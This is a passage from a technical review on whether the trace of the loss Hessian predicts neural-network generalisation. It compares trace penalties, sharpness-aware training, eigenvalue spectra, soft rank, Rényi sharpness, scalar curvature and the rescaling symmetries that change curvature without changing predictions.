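They first construct by hand a small transformer that computes such a function exactly. Because it fits every example, the trace of the squared error's Hessian is twice the mean squared gradient norm of the output. They prove that this trace grows no faster than ωD³, regardless of the string's length. The squared norm of the weights grows no faster than D³ + log(T)²ωD.

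Training is unlikely to find the hand-built network's exact weights. The theorem therefore covers every interpolating solution whose weight norm is no larger than that network's and whose trace, averaged over Gaussian noise, is also no larger. For such a solution, the expected test loss under noise is at most s²(O(ωD³) + P) plus a complexity term that contains the hand-built network's squared norm. P accounts for the change in the Hessian as the noise moves the weights, so it replaces the s⁴ terms above.

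Lintilhac and Shaikh assume that training finds a solution of this kind, but even a learner that minimised a weighted sum of loss, norm and trace might accept a larger norm in exchange for a smaller trace. Their evidence for the assumption comes from small transformers trained on 8,192 random strings of 20 bits, with D from 1 to 5 and ω from 1 to 20. The norms and traces of the trained networks were roughly 100 times smaller than those of the hand-built ones. The measured generalisation gap increased with D and ω, as the bound predicts, although most other accounts would also predict larger gaps for harder functions.

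The strength of the bound depends on P. For D = 2, ω = 10 and T = 20, the bound is informative with 8,192 training examples if P is measured on the hand-built network. With the proved limit on P, it needs about 2 × 10⁹ examples to be informative, although only about a million 20-bit strings exist. The measured version also depends on a constant for how much the loss varies between inputs. Lintilhac and Shaikh estimated values between 0.01 and 0.1 and used 0.01. At 0.1, the complexity term would be ten times as large for the same noise.

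### Penalising the trace directly

The most direct way to lower the trace is to train on L(w) + λ tr(H) for a small constant λ. Liu and colleagues did this in 2023, motivated by a 2020 bound by Wei, Kakade and Ma that contains the average trace but applies only to linear models. They extended the idea to deep networks by analogy and left a proof for future work.

The method estimates the trace at each training step with one to ten random-sign probes. A faster variant sets most entries of each probe to zero, so only a random subset of the weights contributes. With one probe per step, this variant took 1.2 to 1.3 times as long as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, the full estimator raised the test accuracy of ResNet-18 from 94.00% to 95.59%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the faster variant raised the test accuracy of a wider network from 74.61%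 to 80.31%.

The second gain may mostly reflect a weak baseline, since Wu and colleagues reported 81.84% on CIFAR-100 for the same wide architecture without any trace penalty, and Foret and colleagues reported 81.2%. The gains on text were small. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 95.65 to 94.86 for one type of recurrent network and from 111.64 to 109.03 for another. Liu and colleagues' tables do not include the traces of the trained networks, so we cannot tell how much flatter the solutions became.

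Wu and colleagues (2023) do report traces. Their method, CR-SAM, builds on the sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) of Foret and colleagues, which moves the weights a short distance uphill and uses the gradient at that point for the training step. CR-SAM adds the penalty α log tr(H) + β log ‖g‖, where g is the gradient and α is larger than β. After training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, they measured these values on the test set:

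| Training method | Trace | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 32,674 | 78.34% |
| SAM | 14,177 | 79.81% |
| CR-SAM | 7,968 | 80.76% |

On ImageNet, a much larger image set, CR-SAM was 1.16 percentage points more accurate than SAM with ResNet-50 and 1.77 points more accurate with a vision transformer. The ordering in the table is what we would expect from the case for the trace. But CR-SAM also penalises the gradient norm, and it measures curvature along the gradient instead of along random directions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the trace.

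Wu and colleagues also found the plain trace misleading late in training. It rose and then fell, while SAM's single uphill step became a steadily worse approximation to the highest nearby loss. They took the worsening approximation as a sign of growing curvature, so they prefer to divide the trace by the gradient norm. That ratio can be useful during training, but it grows without limit near a minimum with a nonzero trace, because the gradient approaches zero.

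### Lowering the trace with gradients alone

Differentiating a trace penalty takes third derivatives of the loss, but random perturbations can approximate its gradient with less computation. The average of ∇L(w + δ) over the noise is the gradient of E[L(w + δ)], which is approximately ∇L(w) + (s²/2) ∇tr(H). A method that computes each gradient at randomly perturbed weights therefore approximately minimises the loss plus (s²/2) tr(H).

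But each perturbed gradient also contains the term Hδ. This term averages to zero, but its size is proportional to s, while the useful part is proportional to s², so when the noise is small, Hδ easily masks the useful part. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-34 on three image datasets and found that plain Gaussian noise improved test accuracy over SGD by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. They then averaged the gradients at w + δ and w − δ, which cancels Hδ. This improved accuracy over SGD by 2.5 points on aircraft images, 1.4 on indoor scenes and 4.9 on retina scans, but required twice as many gradient computations.

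In a wider comparison with SAM and three other methods on six datasets, they report a 15.8% lower trace and up to 2.4% higher test accuracy. The top eigenvalue also fell, by 9.7%, so the accuracy gain could be due to either decrease.

Ahn and colleagues prove how quickly perturbed gradients can lead to a flatter minimum. They call a minimum flat if no small move along the minimiser manifold, the connected surface of minima, lowers the trace to first order. For the loss (x₁x₂ − 1)², every point with x₁x₂ = 1 is a minimum, and the trace there is 2x₁² + 2x₂². The trace is about 200 at (10, 0.1), and its lowest value is 4, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

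Their first algorithm takes ordinary gradient steps until the gradient is small. It then computes the gradient at a point a short random step away, removes the component parallel to the ordinary gradient, and adds the rest to the update. On average, this added term moves the update in a direction that reduces the trace. For a target accuracy ε, the algorithm needs on the order of ε⁻³ gradient computations.

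The second algorithm resembles SAM. It steps along the gradient of a single training example with a random sign, and in high dimensions it needs only about ε⁻²/d computations. It needs so few because, if each example has one output, an interpolating solution has at most as many curved directions as training examples. The gradient of one example lies among those directions, while a random direction in a large network is almost entirely flat. Both proofs assume that the loss is four times differentiable near the minima, which excludes ReLU networks at their kinks.

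To test the algorithms, Ahn and colleagues started ResNet-18 from a deliberately bad minimum, with 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 48% test accuracy. They set the learning rate too low for plain SGD to leave that minimum. Both algorithms improved test accuracy while training accuracy stayed at 100%, and the trace fell steadily. The SAM-like version worked better, especially with one example at a time. This shows that moving from a very poor solution to a flatter one can improve test accuracy. It is weaker evidence about the solutions that ordinary training finds, which already have much better test accuracy.

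In October 2025, Bruno and colleagues combined perturbed gradients with Langevin dynamics, which adds more random noise to every update. Over a long run, ordinary Langevin dynamics visits weights w with probability proportional to exp(−βL(w)), so a larger β makes low-loss weights relatively more likely. Perturbed gradients change the loss in this formula to approximately L + (s²/2) tr(H). The team set s = β^(−(1+η)/4) with η = 0.1, so as β grows, the trace term's weight in the exponent, βs²/2, increases while the factor βs⁴ on the remainder shrinks.

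Their theorem limits the distance between the distribution that the method samples and the intended one, but part of that limit is proportional to β^(−η/4)√d, where d is the number of parameters. If we ignore constants, making this part smaller than 1 requires β to exceed d²⁰, which is about 10¹⁴⁶ for a network with 21 million parameters. The perturbation would then be far too small to matter, so the theorem doesn't explain the method's results on real networks.

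The method gives good results for the amount of computation it uses. With it, ResNet-34 reached 61.51% test accuracy on a version of CIFAR-100 with labelling errors, compared with 58.47% for SGD and 59.18% for SAM. An epoch, one pass through the training data, took 23.7 seconds, against 22.0 for SGD and 41.3 for SAM. On the corresponding version of CIFAR-10, SAM was slightly more accurate, at 91.53% to 91.37%. Bruno and colleagues measured a smaller trace and a smaller top eigenvalue with the method than with SGD on that dataset.

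## What the trace discards: the shape of the spectrum

The trace is the same at minimum A, which has a single steep direction, and at minimum B, where the loss curves gently in every direction. Several groups of researchers therefore consider the trace the wrong summary, but they disagree about which minimum is flatter.

### Spectra of trained networks

Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed the full spectrum of networks with a few thousand parameters. After training, most eigenvalues lay in a bulk close to zero, and a few outliers were far larger. The Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian explains both the bulk and the outliers. For a network with one output, it is a sum of one matrix per training example, each with a single nonzero eigenvalue. The sum has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are examples,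 so any parameters beyond that number add only zero eigenvalues. If the examples within a class are similar, their matrices nearly coincide, and we expect roughly one large eigenvalue per class.

To test this, Sagun and colleagues drew points from between 2 and 50 clusters and trained a small ReLU network to classify them by cluster. The number of outliers matched the number of clusters to within one. The rule is less clear for networks with tanh units, a smooth alternative to ReLU. With 2 to 20 clusters, the largest gap in the spectrum came after only two or three eigenvalues. In another experiment, they kept the same training set of 1,000 handwritten digits and widened the hidden layers from 10 units to 70. The large eigenvalues hardly changed, and the extra parameters only enlarged the bulk. Raising the batch size from 10 to 512 left the number of outliers the same but made them larger.

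The bulk of tiny eigenvalues can dominate the trace. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports nine outliers for an image classifier, the largest about 62,000 times the size of the eigenvalues in the bulk. Ten million positive eigenvalues of the bulk's size would add up to about 160 times the top eigenvalue.

When a network is too large for its Hessian spectrum to be computed exactly, researchers estimate it with Lanczos quadrature. The method repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian and condenses the results into a small matrix. The eigenvalues of this matrix approximate those of the Hessian, beginning with the most extreme, and each has a weight that gives the share of the spectrum it represents. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a language model with 150 million parameters, using 1,200 Hessian-vector products per spectrum,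 which resolves eigenvalues down to about a millionth of the largest.

In the runs with small and medium batches, the number of large eigenvalues was about the size of the model's vocabulary (8,192). These eigenvalues came mostly from the final layer, which scores each possible next word. The rest formed a long tail in which the k-th eigenvalue was roughly proportional to a power of k, with fitted exponents of about −0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and −0.65 for the Hessian.

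With a power of 1, every tenfold range of k contributes equally to the sum, so eigenvalues 10,001 to 100,000 add as much to the trace as eigenvalues 100,001 to 1,000,000. With a power of 0.65, each range adds more than twice as much as the one before. Like A, real spectra have few steep directions, but a large part of their trace may come from eigenvalues that are individually tiny.

### How the data affect the spectrum

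Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derived eigenvalues for linear networks, which have no activation functions, trained as classifiers with a squared-error loss. They assume that the inputs spread equally in all directions and that neighbouring layers are balanced, meaning that they stretch their inputs by matching amounts. If the inputs have unit spread and the network fits the labels exactly, the top eigenvalue with L layers is

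L × p^(1 − 1/L),

where p is the share of training examples that belong to the largest class.

For two layers and ten equal classes, this gives a top eigenvalue of 2√0.1, or about 0.63. If one class grows to half of the data and the other nine share the rest equally, the top eigenvalue rises to 1.41. By the same formulas, the trace is proportional to the sum of the square roots of the class shares, which falls from 3.16 to 2.83. The unbalanced dataset leads to a solution that is more than twice as sharp by the top eigenvalue but about 11% flatter by the trace.

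Singh and colleagues then dropped their assumptions one at a time. The top eigenvalue still rose with the largest class share when they started from unbalanced layers, and tanh units gave a similar pattern. The relationship no longer held with raw image inputs, whose spread differs greatly between directions. On real data, the geometry of the inputs may matter more than the labels.

### Minima A and B under seven measures

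The main alternatives to the trace are also single numbers computed from the eigenvalues λ_k. In this table, the log-determinant and the soft rank both use a constant of 0.01, which keeps them defined when some eigenvalues are zero.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | Sharper minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Σ λ_k | 100 | 100 | equal |
| Top eigenvalue | λ₁ | 100 | 1 | A |
| Largest stable gradient-descent step | 2/λ₁ | 0.02 | 2 | A |
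| Log-determinant | Σ ln(λ_k + 0.01) | −451 | 1 | B |
| Soft rank | Σ λ_k/(λ_k + 0.01) | 1 | 99 | B |
| Rényi sharpness | minus the entropy of λ_k/tr(H) | 0 | −4.6 | A |
| Scalar curvature | tr(H)² − tr(H²) | 0 | 9,900 | B |

The rivals disagree with one another as well as with the trace, because each answers a different question about the minimum.

### The steepest direction

The largest eigenvalue determines whether gradient descent can settle at a minimum. On a quadratic loss, one step of size η multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. The displacement shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires η < 2/λ. With η = 0.03, the factor for the curved direction at A is −2, so each step doubles the displacement and reverses its sign. At B the factor is 0.97, so the weights move steadily towards the minimum. Gradient descent with this step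 size can therefore stay at B but not at A, although their traces are equal.

Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when networks train on the full dataset at every step, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then oscillates around that value. This regime is called the edge of stability. To look for it in their language model, Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation around saved checkpoints. They trained on the approximation with the learning rate and batch size multiplied by factors from ¼ to 4, using ten random seeds for each combination. The model was at the edge of stability at every batch size they tried. With large batches, curvature alone set the stability limit, but with small and medium batches, the limit came from the noise of sampling examples.

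When noise sets the limit, the trace can matter more than the top eigenvalue. Take a linear model with loss ½(error)² that can fit its data exactly, and suppose that every input x has squared length T. The Hessian is the mean of the matrices xxᵀ, so its trace is T. Let δ be the displacement from an exact solution. If we train on one randomly chosen example at a time, a step changes the squared length of δ, on average, from ‖δ‖² to

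‖δ‖² − η(2 − ηT) δᵀHδ.

The distance shrinks only if η < 2/T, where T is the trace. If all inputs have length 10 and lie along a single direction, the Hessian matches the one at A. If they spread evenly over 100 directions, it matches the one at B. When training on one example at a time, the largest stable step is 0.02 in both cases, although full-batch gradient descent could use a step a hundred times larger at B.

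Another argument for the top eigenvalue is that it bounds the increase in loss from any small weight change of a given size, not only the average increase. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* points out that a minimum whose top eigenvalue is near zero must be flat. A minimum whose trace is near zero must also be flat, because the eigenvalues at a minimum are non-negative and the largest cannot exceed their sum. But a flat minimum can have a large trace. For example, a network with ten million eigenvalues of 0.0001 has a trace of 1,000 but no steep direction.

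### Bounding the top eigenvalue from two traces

A theorem that Wolkowicz and Styan published in 1980 limits the top eigenvalue using only tr(H) and tr(H²). Let m = tr(H)/d be the mean eigenvalue and s² = tr(H²)/d − m² the variance of the eigenvalues. Then

m + s/√(d − 1) ≤ λ₁ ≤ m + s√(d − 1).

The upper bound follows from the fact that deviations from the mean sum to zero. If λ₁ exceeds the mean by t, the deviations of the other d − 1 eigenvalues sum to −t. The sum of their squares is smallest when these deviations are all equal, and that minimum is t²/(d − 1). The total squared deviation ds² is therefore at least t² + t²/(d − 1), which gives t ≤ s√(d − 1).

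At A the mean is 1 and s is √99, so the upper bound is exact at 1 + 99 = 100. At B all eigenvalues are equal, so s is zero and both bounds are 1. The upper bound is looser for a spectrum with several outliers. If ten eigenvalues are 10 and ninety are 0, the trace is again 100 and the largest eigenvalue is 10, but the bounds are about 1.3 and 30.8. In a very large network, the upper bound is close to the Frobenius norm.

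These bounds require almost no extra computation. Hutchinson's estimator already computes Hz for each random probe z, and the average of ‖Hz‖² over probes estimates tr(H²). The ratio tr(H)²/tr(H²) then gives a rough count of the curved directions, which is 1 at A, 10 in the example with ten outliers and 100 at B. Reporting this ratio with the trace could remove much of the ambiguity. The 2026 work on these bounds instead derives formulas for both traces in a network with one hidden layer of smooth units, and finds that the bound on λ₁ depends on the size of the weights, the width of the hidden layer and how close the training inputs are to being orthogonal.

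### Basin volume

Other critics think that the trace gives large eigenvalues too much influence. *Hessian and Basin volume*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the trace "simply the wrong measure" of how broad a basin is. Define the basin as the region around a minimum where the loss rises by less than a threshold T. Along an eigenvector, the loss rises by ½λx² at distance x, so it reaches the threshold at x = √(2T/λ). The basin is an ellipsoid with these radii, and its volume is proportional to

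1/√(λ₁λ₂…λ_d) = 1/√det(H).

The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so halving any one of them enlarges the volume by the same factor. The trace falls much more when the halved eigenvalue is large than when it is small.

If any eigenvalue is zero, the volume is infinite, so the post adds a constant c to every eigenvalue. Part of c is the strength of weight decay, which adds real curvature to the loss in every direction. The rest depends on how widely the initial weights are spread, because volume far from any plausible starting point doesn't matter. With c = 0.01, the basin at A is about 10⁹⁸ times larger than the basin at B.

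The argument for volume is that training from a random start should be more likely to end in a large basin than in a small one. Volume also fits Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description-length argument, in which the number of bits needed to locate a basin grows with the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. By this count, the basin at A takes about 326 fewer bits to locate than the basin at B.

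The size of the advantage depends heavily on c. Reducing c to 0.0001 raises the ratio of volumes from 10⁹⁸ to 10¹⁹⁷, although neither Hessian has changed, because the flat directions at A account for almost all of its volume and c sets their length. If c is much larger than every eigenvalue, the logarithm of λ + c is approximately ln c + λ/c, so the log-determinant is approximately a constant plus tr(H)/c, and the trace is the right summary.

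It is also unclear where one basin ends. Sagun and colleagues trained an image classifier with batches of 1,000 examples, then continued from the same weights with batches of 32. The second phase raised test accuracy by about one percentage point, and the loss had no barrier along the straight line between the two solutions. They conclude that both solutions were in the same basin, although such a gain would usually suggest a move to a better one, and that it is misleading to picture separate wide and narrow basins.

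### Soft rank and the Takeuchi criterion

In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) defend flatness but replace the trace with the soft rank, tr(H(H + cI)⁻¹), where c is the weight decay coefficient. An eigenvalue λ contributes λ/(λ + c), which is close to 1 when λ is far above c and close to 0 when λ is far below it. Increasing the curvature of an already sharply curved direction therefore barely changes the soft rank.

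Their argument builds on the Takeuchi information criterion, a result from 1976 about the generalisation gap of a fitted model. Let θ* be the weights with the lowest expected loss on new data. The gradient g of the training loss at θ* is not quite zero, because the training set is a finite sample of n examples. It has mean zero and covariance C/n, where C is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. Training moves the weights from θ* to approximately θ* − H⁻¹g. This move lowers the training loss by ½gᵀH⁻¹g and raises the expected test loss by the same amount, so the average generalisation gap is

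tr(CH⁻¹)/n.

In directions of higher curvature, a given gradient error moves the weights less, but gradients also tend to vary more between examples. These two effects cancel exactly if C = H. Shoham and colleagues show that this holds when the network is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, and when its errors and confidence are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. Each curved direction then adds 1/n to the gap, whatever its curvature. With weight decay c, the gap is about the soft rank divided by n. For n = 10,000 training examples, that is 0.0001 at A and 0.0099 at B.

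Shoham and colleagues prove that the soft rank is an upper limit on the asymptotic gap in this case, and that it equals the gap up to an error proportional to the weight decay. This is slightly weaker than their description of the soft rank as exactly the gap. The derivation also assumes a unique best set of weights and lets the number of examples grow while the network stays the same size. Most large networks have more parameters than examples, so the theory may not describe them well.

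If the network is not calibrated, the estimate needs an extra factor, tr(C)/tr(H), which compares the network's errors with its uncertainty. Training data does not give the right value of this factor for an overfitted network, because the factor falls towards zero on training examples, where the network is confident and right, and grows on test examples, where it is sometimes confident and wrong. The estimate from the soft rank alone is therefore good only when overfitting is mild.

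They trained three small architectures on three image datasets, with 5,000 to 20,000 training examples and various learning rates, batch sizes and weight decays. They used Kendall's τ to compare each measure with the generalisation gap. This coefficient is 1 if two quantities rank all the networks identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The soft rank scored 0.84 and the log-determinant 0.82, compared with 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the top eigenvalue. Some of the advantage of the two best measures may come from weight decay instead of from the spectrum, because weight decay varied between runs and enters both measures directly as c.

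Sharp minima are better than flat ones when the aim is to recover the true parameters of a calibrated model, because the data determine a parameter more precisely when the loss curves steeply along it. Shoham and colleagues note that the expected squared error in the parameters is then tr(H⁻¹)/n without weight decay.

### Rényi sharpness

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that an even spectrum is best, because a network with no especially steep direction is less vulnerable when test data differ from training data. To measure evenness they divide each eigenvalue by the trace, so that the results p_k add up to 1 like probabilities. They then take the Rényi entropy of order α,

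(1/(1 − α)) ln Σ p_k^α,

where α is a positive number other than 1. The entropy is largest if all the p_k are equal, and Rényi sharpness is the entropy with its sign reversed. For α = 2 the entropy is the logarithm of tr(H)²/tr(H²), the count of curved directions given above. At A the sharpness is 0 for every order, and at B it is −ln 100, or about −4.6, so A is the sharper minimum.

Rényi sharpness depends only on the proportions among the eigenvalues, not on the overall size of the curvature. If we multiply every eigenvalue at B by 1,000, the loss rises 1,000 times as fast in every direction, but the Rényi sharpness stays at −4.6. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage, because rescaling a ReLU network's layers multiplies each layer's Hessian by a constant and so leaves the layer's Rényi sharpness unchanged.

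They also prove two bounds on the test loss that contain the Rényi sharpness of one layer. One is a PAC-Bayes bound whose prior is uniform over a ball of weights and whose posterior is uniform over an ellipsoid around the solution. Its complexity penalty consists of the Rényi sharpness, a logarithm of the number of examples and a constant. Scaling up all the eigenvalues equally shrinks the ellipsoid, which raises the penalty without changing the Rényi term, so the "constant" must depend on the size of the curvature. If two minima have curvature of different sizes, comparing their Rényi sharpness therefore does not compare their bounds.

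The experimental case is stronger. Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers with different optimisers, learning rates and weight decays. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Kendall's τ between Rényi sharpness and the generalisation gap was between 0.59 and 0.78 for single layers and 0.48 for the whole network, while for the trace it was −0.05. On two harder image sets, τ was 0.78 and 0.83 for whole-network Rényi sharpness and −0.54 and −0.76 for the trace, so networks with smaller traces tended to have larger gaps.

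However, they chose the order α for each result after seeing which one gave the highest correlation, whereas the trace has no setting to tune. They also give a rule for choosing α from the shape of a layer's spectrum, which correctly predicted whether the best α was above or below 1 in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. Their training method, which penalises Rényi sharpness, reached 75.71% accuracy with ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, compared with 74.86% for SAM. This improvement is little evidence about the spectrum itself, because the method replaces the Hessian with squared gradients.

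The soft rank favours A and Rényi sharpness favours B, yet each paper reports a strong correlation with the generalisation gap. Neither tests the other's measure, and the networks and settings differ. The underlying disagreement is about what a curved direction represents. Shoham and colleagues treat it as one more direction in which noise in the training set can mislead the fit, while Zhang and colleagues argue that having more such directions spreads the curvature out, so a shift in the data is less likely to hit a very steep one.

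### Negative eigenvalues and scalar curvature

All of these comparisons assume that no eigenvalue is negative, but some may be negative where training stops. Sagun and colleagues kept training well after the loss had stopped improving noticeably and still found negative eigenvalues, though they were orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers. As the networks grew, the proportion of negative eigenvalues stayed the same.

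Larger models can have stronger negative curvature. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spectrum of an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters and found very large negative eigenvalues. They measured the loss on a sample of Wikipedia text, where the model need not be near a minimum even if it is near one for its training data. They also used only ten Lanczos steps, so the estimate is coarse. Meterez and colleagues also found negative eigenvalues in their language model. After they rescaled the Hessian by Adam's step size for each parameter, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones with batches of 64 and much larger with batches of 1,024.

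Small negative eigenvalues can lower the trace substantially if there are enough of them. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) treats an eigenvalue as meaningfully negative only if its size exceeds 0.1% of the top eigenvalue, since estimates cannot reliably distinguish smaller ones from zero. This cutoff is sensible for detecting saddle points. But if the top eigenvalue is 100, a million eigenvalues of −0.001 are all too small to count, and together they lower the trace by 1,000.

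Pouplin and colleagues object to the trace because of this kind of cancellation, which can occur where training stops but not at a true minimum. They propose to replace the trace with the scalar curvature of the loss surface, a quantity from differential geometry that compares the volume of a small ball on the surface with that of an ordinary ball of the same radius. Where the gradient is zero, it is

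S = tr(H)² − tr(H²) = 2 Σ_{i<j} λ_iλ_j.

In the second form, S is a sum of products of pairs of eigenvalues, so it is 0 when only one direction is curved. This is the case at A, where the loss surface is a trough, like a sheet of paper bent along one line. Scalar curvature depends only on distances measured along the surface, and bending a sheet does not change those distances, so S is the same at A as for a level surface. At B, S is 10,000 − 100 = 9,900.

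This contradicts what Pouplin and colleagues say about robustness. They show that a step of length ε from a minimum changes the loss by at most ½ε²√tr(H²), and they claim that a smaller S implies a smaller tr(H²). A and B are a counterexample. A has the smaller S, but its tr(H²) is 10,000, compared with 100 at B, and the worst small step raises the loss 100 times as much at A as at B. The claim fails because S is the difference tr(H)² − tr(H²), and a smaller difference doesn't imply that the subtracted term is smaller. Even if the claim were true, a smaller tr(H²) would only lower the upper limit on the change in loss, not necessarily the change itself.

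Pouplin and colleagues tested S by comparing two trained networks that differed only in their starting weights. After they added noise to the weights, the network with S ≈ 430 was more robust than the one with S ≈ 610. This doesn't show that S is better than the trace. When many eigenvalues are similar, S is approximately the square of the trace, and the two measures rank networks the same way. Pouplin and colleagues assume such a spectrum in one of their propositions, but others have measured spectra with a few large outliers and a bulk near zero.

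The quantity S = (tr H)² − tr(H²) is twice the sum of the products of pairs of eigenvalues. If the trace is zero but the Hessian is not, the point is a saddle and S equals −tr(H²), which is negative. But these products can cancel. With eigenvalues 2, 2 and −1, they are 4, −2 and −2, so S is zero even though the trace is 3 and the point is neither flat nor a minimum.

Pouplin and colleagues also object that the trace averages over batches, whereas S does not. Their counterexample uses non-symmetric matrices, and the Hessian of a smooth loss is always symmetric, but the claim holds for symmetric matrices too. Two batches whose Hessians have diagonals (2, 0) and (0, 2) each have S = 0, while their average, the identity matrix, has S = 2. This does not seem like an advantage for S, since two batches that are flat by this measure combine into a dataset that is not.

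Their worked example is the function f(u, v) = e^(−cu) sin u sin v, which becomes flatter as u increases. The formula they print for the trace of its Hessian appears to contain a slip. Differentiating twice with respect to u and twice with respect to v, and adding the results, gives

tr(H) = e^(−cu) [(c² − 2) sin u − 2c cos u] sin v.

The printed formula has −2u cos u where it should have −2c cos u. With the paper's value c = 0.1, it gives a trace of −6.7 at u = 2π and v = π/2, but the correct value is −0.11.

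With the correct formula, the example gives no reason to prefer either measure at the minima. At every minimum the two eigenvalues are about 1.005 and 0.995 times e^(−cu), so S is almost exactly half the square of the trace, and both S and the trace shrink as u increases. The two measures differ at the saddles, where u and v are both multiples of π. The eigenvalues there are e^(−cu) and −e^(−cu), so the trace is zero and S is −2e^(−2cu).

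## Changing the trace without changing the predicted labels

All the measures compared at A and B are computed from the Hessian, which depends on how a network's weights represent its function. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have very different traces. A network can also become more confident during training, so that its trace falls almost to zero while every predicted label stays the same.

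The smallest example has one hidden ReLU unit with an input weight a and an output weight b, both positive. For a positive input x, the network predicts abx. With a single training example, x = 1 and y = 1, and half the squared error as the loss,

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

This is half the loss that illustrated Ahn and colleagues' definition of a flat minimum, so the minima again lie on the curve ab = 1, and they all compute the same function. The trace on the curve is a² + b², where b² is the second derivative with respect to a, and a² is the second derivative with respect to b. It equals 2 at a = b = 1 and 100.01 at a = 10, b = 0.1. One eigenvalue is always zero because the loss does not change along the curve, so the trace is also the top eigenvalue.

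Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on both weights raises the loss by about 0.0001 on average at the first point and by 0.005 at the second, where a small change in b is a large fraction of b. Someone who plans to round the weights should therefore prefer the first network. But the two networks have the same error on every test set, despite the 50-fold difference in trace.

### Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network

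Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the same thing happens in ReLU networks of any size. If the input to a ReLU unit grows by a positive factor α, so does its output. Multiplying the weights of one layer by α and dividing those of the next layer by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. This is the rescaling symmetry. It divides each second derivative within the first layer by α² and multiplies each one within the second layer by α². If T₁ and T₂ are the traces of the two layers' blocks of the Hessian, the trace after rescaling is

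T₁/α² + α²T₂.

Unless both are zero, we can make this as large as we like. Every network that generalises well therefore has a copy that computes exactly the same function but has a very large trace and top eigenvalue.

The copy can be sharp in many directions. Dinh and colleagues prove that in a deeper network at least r − n eigenvalues can exceed any chosen value, where r is the number of nonzero eigenvalues and n is the number of weights in the smallest layer. This guarantees nothing if n is larger than r, which is possible when there are few training examples. They conjecture that the number of large eigenvalues is high for thin, deep networks.

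Volume is no better than the trace as a measure of flatness. In the two-weight example, the points where ab is within δ of 1 form a strip around the curve. The strip narrows as a grows, but its area between a = 1 and a = A is 2δ ln A, which grows without limit as A increases. Dinh and colleagues prove that, for a network with one hidden layer, the region of nearly constant loss around any minimum with nonzero layers has infinite volume. This is another reason the basin-volume argument needs its constant c.

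Rescaling can increase the trace without limit, but it cannot reduce it below 2√(T₁T₂), the minimum of T₁/α² + α²T₂ over α. Papers sometimes overlook this lower limit. For example, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) write in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* that rescaling can make the curvature arbitrarily large or small, but it cannot make it arbitrarily small when both layers have some curvature.

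Weight normalisation writes a weight vector as s·v/‖v‖, where the number s sets its length and the vector v sets only its direction. Multiplying v by a positive number α changes no prediction and divides the curvature with respect to v by α². Dinh and colleagues note that any minimum can therefore be made as sharp or as flat as we like with respect to v, and they expect batch normalisation to behave similarly.

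A change of variables can also change the trace without changing the predicted labels, and it doesn't require any symmetry. If we replace a weight θ by η, with θ = 10η, the curvature along η is 100 times the curvature along θ. A nonlinear change of variables can sharpen one minimum and leave another unchanged, which can reverse their ranking. Dinh and colleagues conclude that curvature has no bearing on generalisation until someone specifies and justifies the parametrisation.

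Later work considers a larger set of symmetries. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes a free scaling factor for each hidden unit, so a layer of 1,000 ReLU units has a 1,000-dimensional family of weights that compute the same function. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) prove a general result for losses that stay constant under a continuous family of linear maps, exp(λA), where A is a symmetric matrix. The trace is unbounded along this family if A times the Hessian is not zero.

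### Gradients, weight decay and the balance between layers

Granziol replies that gradients have the same defect. In the two-weight example, the gradient is (ab − 1) times the vector (b, a). The points a = b ≈ 1.05 and a = 10, b = 0.11 both have ab = 1.1 and compute the same function, but the gradient has length 0.15 at the first and 1.0 at the second. Gradient descent finds good solutions anyway, and nobody rescales the layers during training. This is a fair defence of comparing networks trained by the same procedure, but it does not make the trace a property of the function. Gradient descent works even if the gradient's length is unrelated to test error, whereas a quantity used to predict test error has to be related to it.

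The practical question is therefore whether training ends at badly unbalanced weights. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that rescaling a fully connected network's parameters partway through training caused a spike in sharpness, which quickly faded as training continued. The network was learning handwritten digits from 500 examples. The two-weight example suggests a reason. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if its step size is below 2 divided by the top eigenvalue, which is about 0.02 at a = 10, b = 0.1. A step size of 0.1 rules out that minimum but still permits a = 4, b = 0.25, where the trace is eight times its value at a = b = 1. Training therefore rules out extreme imbalance but can leave enough to affect a comparison.

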